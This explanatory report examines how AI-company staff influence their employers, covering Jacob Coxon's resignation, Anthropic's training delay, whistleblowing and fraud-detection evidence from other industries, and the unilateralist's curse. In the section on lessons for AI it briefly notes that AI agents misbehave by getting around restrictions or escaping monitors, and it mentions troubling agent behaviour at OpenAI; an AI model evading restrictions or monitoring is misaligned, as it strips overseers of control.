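The letter may have mattered more because it showed insiders each other's views. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. An engineer who thinks development is too fast may keep quiet because she assumes her bosses disagree. After July, she could see their names among the signatories. This would have made it easier to speak up in September, though nobody has shown that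 it did.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he wasn't calling it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build this technology.

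Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, made a similar statement. Coxon's departure drew attention to his warning, and support from colleagues still at the company made it harder to dismiss him as one unhappy recruit who had lasted four months.

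His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) found a broader reaction among lawmakers, including some who rarely take a strong line on AI, than after earlier warnings from AI staff. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause on advanced AI and a special committee.

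Congressional leaders were much less excited. The House had four working days left before the November election, and its Speaker planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority.

Coxon also gets credit for some things that were already happening. Senator John Thune, the majority leader, told Reuters in July that he had been working on an AI bill "for quite a while". Two days after the resignation, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week, which they can hardly have drafted in two days. Coxon probably did make the subject feel more urgent. By 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan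 moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The Hugging Face break-in makes his effect even harder to isolate. It contributed to his decision to resign, and it would have worried Congress even without him. The day after his post, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, but the behavior of its own agents had already given it ample reason to do so. In October, Anthropic offered lawmakers its own draft bill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

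At the end of November, nearly three months after the resignation, Lotz (2026) could still write in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the states had led on AI regulation so far.

Local politicians moved faster. New York's City Council invited Coxon and other former AI researchers to a hearing on 5 October. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people after the Speaker warned that the council could subpoena them. A city has limited power over how anyone trains a model, but one of the bills under discussion would give whistleblowers a financial incentive to report, in the form of a share of the penalties that AI companies pay.

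### Did staff cause Anthropic's training delay?

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Many worried employees have been asking AI companies to slow their work, but that alone doesn't show that they caused this delay.

In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the company paused pretraining because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, and needed time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He says no incident prompted the pause, and he doesn't mention pressure from staff.

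The case for crediting staff rests mostly on timing and on what Amodei has said elsewhere. The delay came after the July letter and Coxon's resignation, and Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed. He also believes that hiring changes how companies behave. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This belief gives him a reason to keep cautious researchers happy. Mowshowitz cautions that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

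But Amodei had signed the July letter and published an essay in September calling for a slowdown, so staff can't easily claim to have pushed him towards one. Anthropic also faced other pressures. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Congress was considering new rules. A test result had been enough to make OpenAI pause training in August.

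The evidence seems too weak to give staff either all the credit for the delay or none. They probably made it easier for Amodei, who already wanted one. Records of who first proposed the delay, and of whether managers discussed resignations or recruitment, could clarify how much influence staff had. A delay that Amodei opposed would be a better test of their power.

The six-week delay also slows AI down less than it seems to. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made with its model. It estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5–7% of the delay's length, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

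Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things. With a six-week delay, Anthropic may lose part of its lead and may have enough time to fix real weaknesses in its security, but the delay may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the next one. This could matter more than the late start to pretraining. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this while AI was speeding up AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Staff who want to slow AI development would therefore do better to ask for longer waiting periods than for another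 late start.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's announced delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected "safety-washing", because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be turning to post-training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, someone would blow the whistle. That is plausible, since many employees would know, but whether any of them spoke up would depend on the protections and reporting channels they had.

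### Who is left when the cautious resign?

A company that loses its most worried employees may become more reckless. If ten people each have an independent one in five chance of reporting a problem, and five of them resign over something else first, the chance of at least one report falls from about 89% to about 67%.

OpenAI's experience in 2024 supports this worry. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on control of superhuman AI, left in May, and the company dissolved the team. Leike continued his alignment work at Anthropic, so the field kept his expertise even though OpenAI lost it.

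The harm from a resignation depends a lot on the job. When a safety tester leaves, the company loses a check on its work. Coxon trained models, so his departure took away a little of the labour he thought was dangerous, and he didn't take it to a competitor. People who resign can also do things that employees can't. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit terms in 2024 helped get those terms dropped for everyone.

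Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to several former employees whom Nolan (2026) interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The new company had a safety team before it had a product. It also became another competitor in the AI race, with more than 5,000 employees and a stock market value of over $1 trillion. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters against AI that builds better AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replies that it has made companies compete on safety. Both claims can be true, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the seven had stayed.

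### Do rivals simply take over the work?

Open letters and resignations often change what a company does, but other companies may take over the work. If the protest against Google's work on Project Maven was meant to stop the military from using AI on drone footage, it failed, because the Pentagon carried on with other contractors after Google left. Palantir, a company that makes data analysis software, took over much of the work, and in 2024 it won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. In 2026, OpenAI agreed to work with the Pentagon on the same night that Anthropic's talks with it collapsed.

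The protesters did achieve the narrower aim of keeping themselves and Google out of the work. A refusal can also affect the terms on which another company accepts it. OpenAI might never have added its ban on domestic surveillance if Anthropic hadn't just drawn public attention to that limit. Replacing a supplier also takes the customer time and money, though less when several companies have models of similar quality.

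The best reply to the objection that a rival will take any contract a company refuses is for staff at several companies to refuse together, as the 2026 letter on military use attempted. A company cannot take on work its rival turned down if its own engineers won't do it either. But one willing company can break the agreement, and the letter failed to hold even two. "Pacing the Frontier" reached more companies by asking for much less, and by addressing its request to a government that could bind all of them.

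### Alarmism or marketing?

Some politicians think the warnings are exaggerated. One senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach". Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction.

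Others suspect that the warnings are marketing, since saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. This suspicion is reasonable when the warning comes from a chief executive with shares to sell. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. A single day's rise is weak evidence about motives, but it suggests that the delay did not put investors off.

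Coxon probably wasn't trying to market Anthropic when he attacked it. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns OpenAI shares, but he attacked OpenAI just as harshly.

Coxon's sincerity doesn't make him right about the danger, and the charge of alarmism is harder to answer. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would have to later. This makes him more believable, because someone who wanted to damage the company could easily have invented a scandal. It also leaves officials with nothing to investigate. They could check a claim that a virus test was missing, but experts can dispute a 10% chance of extinction for years.

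Staff who want a particular change would therefore do well to put the general worry and a specific demand in an open letter, and take any confidential evidence to someone the law allows them to tell. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the evidence, while the staff were numerous enough to put pressure on the company, but the two groups shared too little with each other to find out whether they agreed.

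## How often do insiders detect and stop wrongdoing in other fields?

Only a few AI staff have publicly tried to stop something their company was doing, and most of those cases are recent or disputed. Other industries have a much longer record. Employees expose roughly a fifth to a quarter of the business frauds that come to light, more than auditors do. But in other cases, dozens or even thousands of people kept quiet about frauds and dangerous projects for years.

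### Who finds fraud?

The best-known figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, 2,402 investigators each described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so they exposed about 24% of the frauds. Another 14% of the tips were anonymous. If employees sent all of those too, they exposed about 30% of the frauds.

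People who write about AI policy often use a higher number. Ganz and Koch state that whistleblower protections expose 40% of fraud in other industries and internal audits expose 16.5%. They cite a law review article, which cites a 2017 newspaper story. The numbers appear to come from ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), in which tips exposed 39.1% of frauds and internal audits 16.5%.

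Tips exposed 39.1% of the frauds, but that figure includes tips from customers, suppliers and anyone else. Employees sent 51.5% of the tips that year, so they exposed only about 20% of the frauds, which is still more than the 16.5% that internal auditors detected. The survey counted tips whether or not any law protected the people who sent them, so it can't measure the effect of whistleblower protections.

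ACFE counts only fraud against an employer, such as stealing inventory or submitting fake invoices. The company is the victim, so its managers usually want to hear about the fraud. Fraud by a company against its investors is a better guide to what happens when the leaders are responsible for the wrongdoing.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed about 18% of them. Their 2007 working version gives a fuller breakdown with slightly different numbers. Employees exposed 19%, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14% and the SEC 6%.

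| Source | Type of fraud | Exposed by employees | Exposed by auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACFE, 2016 | Against the employer | About 20% | 16.5% (internal auditors) |
| ACFE, 2026 | Against the employer | About 24% | 15% (internal auditors) |
| Dyck and colleagues, 2007 version | By large companies | 19% | 14% |

In the 2007 version, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on auditing, and slightly more than half afterwards. This increase is an encouraging precedent for compulsory AI audits, although the scandals that led to the act had also made people more suspicious.

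Frauds by senior people are harder to catch. In ACFE's 2026 survey, frauds by owners and executives went undetected for a median of 23 months, compared with eight months for frauds by employees. Owners and executives also went unpunished by the organisation in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for employees. Staff seem to know that ordinary channels work badly for reporting senior people. In the 2016 survey, people reporting fraud by executives most often went to the board or its audit committee, and next most often to the police or a regulator.

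### The frauds that nobody reports

All of these percentages are shares of the frauds that somebody found. A fraud that employees saw but didn't report, and that nobody else noticed, wouldn't appear in the data. A survey of investigators therefore can't measure how likely an employee is to report a fraud she sees.

The economists behind the 2010 study later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. The economists based their estimate on a comparison of the frauds that emerged at those companies with those that emerged elsewhere. If employees expose 18% of the frauds that come to light, they expose about 6% of all frauds. This calculation is rough because it combines two studies, but it gives a very different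 impression from the 40% figure.

The figures also leave out frauds that a manager stopped as soon as an employee pointed them out, and frauds that never started because someone feared a colleague would report them. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes research by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, who found that the SEC's programme of paying whistleblowers appears to deter accounting fraud.

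Surveys of ordinary employees avoid part of the problem because they include people who stayed silent. In the 2013 National Business Ethics Survey of American workers, 41% said they had seen misconduct at work in the previous year, and 63% of those said they had reported it. That is a much higher rate than the fraud estimates might suggest. But people may overstate how often they reported misconduct, and most workplace misconduct is far less serious, and less dangerous to report, than a fraud run by the chief executive.

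### Do internal reports prevent trouble?

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the two researchers' summary of an earlier draft, gives the size of the effect. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in their use of internal reporting, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its system more heavily than five in six others do. Over the next three years, the heavier user had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

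A large number of reports is therefore not a sign of an unusually bad company. If it were, these companies should have had more lawsuits. But the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Managers who encourage staff to report problems are probably also better at avoiding them, and the researchers found less reporting at companies with weaker corporate governance.

The data came from NAVEX, which sells the reporting tool that Anthropic uses. The company's own white paper, *Strength in Numbers* (NAVEX Global, 2018), claims that companies with more internal reports had fewer complaints to regulators, but the researchers' summary describes no association between the two.

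In the white paper's data, companies in the computer industry received 5.55 reports per 1,000 employees, compared with 26.01 at utilities. At the computer industry's rate, an AI company with 3,000 employees would receive about 17 reports a year, most of them probably about harassment, pay and other ordinary workplace matters.

### How often do employers retaliate?

In the 2013 survey of American workers, 21% of those who reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. The rate is much higher among people whose cases became famous. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Between 57% and 67% of them suffered retaliation, and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. The figures are ranges because the public record was incomplete in some cases. Whistleblowing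 harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to outsiders. This fits the idea that people go outside after an internal report fails, though the lists would omit cases that a manager quietly fixed. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only famous and successful whistleblowers. An engineer deciding whether to report a missing test to her manager should probably expect something closer to the 21%, while the higher figure is a better guide for one about to accuse the chief executive in public.

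Financial rewards can affect whether employees report fraud. In a passage quoted in Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck and his co-authors conclude that employees generally "seem to lose from whistle blowing". They found an exception where employees could sue on behalf of a defrauded government and keep part of the money recovered. In the 2007 version of their paper, they found that these payments helped expose fraud without producing more frivolous lawsuits.

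### Challenger: managers overruled the engineers

Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. On the evening of 27 January 1986, its engineers told NASA by telephone that Challenger should not launch the next morning. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The company recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C). One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that a failed seal could kill the crew.

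NASA's managers objected strongly to the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk among themselves, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

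The engineers had noticed the danger and spoken up, but they had no power to stop the launch. They also had trouble proving their case, because their charts that night focused on flights with damaged O-rings, and one of those had launched in warm weather, which seemed to undermine their argument.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster examined all 24 earlier flights with available data. The O-rings had shown heat damage on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300. NASA and Thiokol already had the data for this comparison, but nobody showed it to the people deciding whether to launch.

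### Volkswagen: outsiders measured the exhaust

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests. During a test, the cars cleaned their exhaust properly, but on the road they could emit up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 11 million cars with this kind of software worldwide.

Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a manager told them to carry on and not get caught, according to the facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017. As far as anyone knows, no employee told a regulator for almost nine years after that.

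The discovery began when researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in Volkswagen cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014 without seeing the software. Californian officials ran further tests, and Volkswagen gave them false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told the officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. The company confessed two weeks later. About 50 employees came forward after it promised not to dismiss those who did.

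If 50 people had known about the software for nine years, and each had an independent 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, the chance that nobody told would have been 0.99⁴⁵⁰, or about 1%. Either each person was even less likely to talk or, more plausibly, their decisions weren't independent, so having many people who know a secret is a much weaker safeguard than this calculation suggests.

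### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of that work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1974 that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat.

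The first detailed account from a senior insider came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. By then the programme had kept most of its secrets for about 15 years after the treaty.

Fear of the security services explains much of the silence. Compartmentalisation also contributed, and many staff had a harmless explanation for their own part of the work. But some people at the top knew everything and thought they were doing the right thing. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was secretly running a similar programme. He visited American sites in December 1991, found no sign of one, and soon left his job and emigrated. People who believe their rivals are doing the same thing can keep working on a project they would otherwise refuse.

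The programme continued even after Pasechnik defected and the British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private. Soviet officials denied everything, but Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

### A nuclear regulator's formal disagreements

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has had a procedure since 1980 for employees who think the agency has made a mistake about safety. An employee who can't settle the matter informally submits a "differing professional opinion" in writing. A senior manager appoints a panel, normally of three people who weren't involved in the decision, and chooses one of them from names the employee suggests. The panel studies the question and writes a report. The manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to a more senior official.

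The best-known recent case concerned Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chief inspector there, argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. He wanted it shut down until its owner showed that it met them. A commission panel disagreed with him in 2014, he lost his appeal, and the plant kept running.

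Peck didn't get the shutdown, but he got a reasoned reply from people who had studied his argument, and the public could read both sides. This is more than OpenAI promises when an employee raises a safety concern. The procedure's weakness is that the commission's own managers appoint the panel and make the decision. Some staff who used it believe it damaged their careers, even though the commission forbids retaliation. The commission hasn't shown how many accidents the procedure has prevented, which would be very hard to do.

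### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

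The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA runs the system because few pilots would confess their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can take away their licences. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, then publish the reports and send out alerts about urgent hazards.

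People who report also get some protection from penalties. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns about the mistake another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

The aviation reporting system has received some two million reports, so people in aviation clearly trust it. Fatal airline accidents in the United States have become much rarer since the 1970s, but better cockpit warnings, engines and training account for much of that. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to send in. They are most useful for revealing hazards that nobody had thought to look for.

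### Which lessons carry over to AI?

Aviation's system is probably the easiest to copy. AI agents often misbehave in small ways, such as getting around a restriction or escaping a monitor, and a flaw at one company may well exist at others. A body with no power to punish could collect reports of these incidents from staff at every developer, remove the names and trade secrets, and warn the other developers. This would help with negligence and with models that act against their developers' wishes, but it would do little about a chief executive who deliberately misuses a model, just as NASA's system does little about a pilot who crashes on purpose.

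The nuclear procedure suits disagreements about risk, such as the researcher's view that her company's danger threshold for viruses is too high. A panel that included someone she had suggested could at least make the company answer her argument. The Volkswagen case supports outside testing, but outside researchers could test the cars because customers were already driving them. Nobody outside an AI company can test a model that only its staff use.

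The fraud figures apply less well to AI. Fraud is clearly illegal and usually leaves records, so an investigator can compare an invoice with the goods that arrived. The missing virus test is similar, but many warnings about AI are disputed forecasts, more like the argument over the O-rings. A researcher who says that a release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster may have been right even if nothing happens.

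The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers, according to figures in Beri and Baker. It can work through so many tips because it has clear laws to check them against. Beri and Baker warn that violations of AI rules may be less obvious, which could make it harder to sort good reports from bad ones. They suggest an office that advises people on whether they have reasonable grounds for a report.

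Rewards are also harder to copy in AI. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, while the engineer in the earlier example stood to lose $1.5 million. Fines would have to be much larger for rewards to cover such a loss, and whistleblowers would still receive nothing for warning about a danger that breaks no law.

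The biggest difference is how much time insiders have. The typical fraud in ACFE's 2026 survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and the company could then limit its losses by stopping it. Suppose a company's staff have a 10% chance each month of exposing a problem. Their chance of exposing it within 12 months is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If the problem is a dangerous model that the company will release in two weeks, their chance of exposing it before the release is only about 5%.

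People in aviation could also learn from thousands of near misses and, when those weren't enough, from crashes. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, with few similar incidents before it. Reporting systems that gradually improve after each failure are still worth having for smaller failures, but preventing the worst ones requires somebody to act on a warning before there is proof.

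## When should one person's objection stop a project?

Any rule for handling objections trades the risk of stopping a safe project against the risk of letting a dangerous one through. Requiring proof before acting on a warning reduces the first risk but increases the second, and so does requiring more people to object. If a single objection can stop a project, one overcautious reviewer can hold up good work, but if it takes ten, the company may ignore three people who are right.

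### How many objections should it take?

Suppose 20 reviewers judge every project independently. Each has a 2% chance of objecting to a safe project and a 20% chance of objecting to a dangerous one. With these invented figures, each reviewer would miss a dangerous project four times in five.

If each of n reviewers objects with probability p, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of them object:

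P(at least k objections) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i reviewers from n. When one objection is enough to stop a project, the formula shortens to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is one minus the chance that nobody objects. With 20 reviewers, the chance of stopping a safe project is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the chance of stopping a dangerous one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

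| Objections needed | Safe projects stopped | Dangerous projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 99% |
| Two | 6% | 93% |
| Three | 0.7% | 79% |

Requiring two objections instead of one to stop a project prevents most false alarms and lets through only a few more dangerous projects. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous projects are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose two projects in every 100 are dangerous. Lowering the requirement from two objections to one would then stop about 27 more safe projects and 0.12 more dangerous ones per 100, or roughly 230 safe projects for each extra dangerous one. Lowering it from three to two would stop only about 19 more safe projects for each extra dangerous one.

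In this example, one objection should stop the project only if letting a dangerous project through is at least 230 times as bad as stopping a safe one. A pandemic is easily 230 times as bad as a three-day delay. But if the danger is an embarrassing product fault and stopping the project would cancel a year's work, one objection clearly shouldn't be enough.

The reviewers who don't object also provide evidence. A dangerous project should attract about four objections from 20 people, so a project with exactly one is probably safe. Its chance of being dangerous is about 0.4%, lower than the 2% for a project nobody has reviewed. The chance rises to about 5% with exactly two objections and about 39% with three.

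All of this assumes the reviewers have seen the evidence. Suppose they don't see it for half of dangerous projects, perhaps because a manager gave them test results from the wrong version of the model. If they never object to those projects, a company that stops a project after one objection will catch only about 49% of the dangerous ones. Hiring another 20 reviewers would raise that to just under 50%, so showing the existing reviewers the evidence would help far more.

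The figure rises by 17 points, to about 66%, if reviewers who haven't seen the evidence still object 2% of the time, as they do with safe projects. But that increase is luck, because these reviewers would be objecting for the wrong reasons. A manager who looked into those reasons would probably overrule them.

A lone objector therefore deserves much more weight when she has seen something the others haven't, as the engineer who discovered the missing virus test has. If her 19 colleagues think they are looking at results from the final version, their approval is no evidence that the final version is safe. A manager who hears a single objection should ask what the other reviewers have seen before counting how many disagree.

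### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of many people can act alone, the one who acts may well be the one who is most mistaken. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who could each take an action that affects everyone, and who each want to take it only if it would be good overall. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error. If the action would be harmful, each has a probability p of wrongly thinking it would be good. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for a single objection.

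Suppose the true value of going ahead with a project is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people who can each act alone, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with 20 it is about 97%. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

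The problem arises in the model even though nobody in it is selfish or biased, so good intentions don't prevent it. This matters for whistleblowers because they usually seem to mean well. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 well-known cases, at least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have acted at least partly for moral reasons.

Leaks are the most obvious application. In the late 1970s, people thought only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and shutting the public out of the debate. They worked out the mechanism and published it, and that one decision was enough to end the secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether this did more harm than good.

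The curse also applies to blocking. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic of them decides whether it passes. In the example above, a company that gave each of 20 reviewers a veto would stop a third of its safe projects.

Launching a risky system works the same way as leaking. If five developers could each release a dangerous model and four decide against it, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Rivalry can make this worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a developer that fears disaster more may race harder to build artificial general intelligence, provided it believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. This fear pushes all developers towards launching early, unlike random errors of judgement, which differ from one developer to another.

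An AI company where many people can veto a project will therefore tend to stop too many projects. Across an industry with many companies, though, too many projects will tend to launch. Excess caution inside each company could partly offset this, but not fully, because a single company without vetoes can still launch.

### Three remedies and their limits

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, and they describe three ways to achieve this. The simplest is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This works best when people disagree because they know different facts, as with the missing test. But it takes time, people may still disagree afterwards, and the evidence may be dangerous to share.

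People can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks the item is worth, because winning would probably mean she had overestimated it. Someone thinking of leaking a document can likewise ask what it would mean if everyone else with access had considered leaking it and decided against it. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 0.54, and four people only if they estimate it at more than 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect everyone who acts alone, since people who know they are fallible act more cautiously. Few people can calculate such a threshold for a real decision, though, and doing so usually requires some idea of how many others could act.

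The remaining remedy is to keep one's own opinion but defer to the group when acting. People can follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because the decision would no longer fall to whoever has the most extreme view. The group would still have to live with the tallest person's mistakes. Giving a chief executive the final say over releases has the same advantage and weakness, and the chief executive also has a financial interest in launching.

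Deciding who should vote is also hard. A vote among the people able to launch a model would leave out the public, who would bear much of the risk. Bostrom and colleagues add that such a vote may be skewed, because it excludes people who would have been able to act if they hadn't already decided that the project was a bad idea. At an AI company, these would include researchers who refused to join the project or resigned over it.

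Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is an awkward case for a rule of deferring to colleagues. The papers revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with the same security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak, so following the rule would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and his coauthors reply that people may remember the times when acting alone turned out well and forget the times when it didn't. They also suggest that outsiders could count among the imaginary voters. But they accept that if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the unilateralist's curse may bring a group closer to the right amount of unilateral action.

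That last reply probably fits most whistleblowing. Volkswagen's staff, for example, kept quiet about the emissions software for years. Where silence is this common, a rule that makes people even more hesitant could easily do harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people often bring up the curse to stop someone else from acting, and a manager could easily use it that way against a worried engineer. The curse is a poor reason not to make a confidential report to someone who can check it, but a much better reason not to publish a model's weights, which one person can do in a few minutes and nobody can undo.

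### When is whistleblowing a duty?

An employee deciding whether to speak up also has to ask what she owes her employer and everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains that many business ethicists think whistleblowing needs justification because employees have a duty of loyalty to their firms. Others reply that a job is just an exchange of labour for money and creates no such duty.

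The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known answer for people who accept the duty of loyalty. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. They may go public about the safety of a product if they meet three conditions:

- The product will do serious and considerable harm.
- They have told their superiors about their concerns.
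- If their immediate superiors do nothing satisfactory, they have tried every channel inside the company, including the board.

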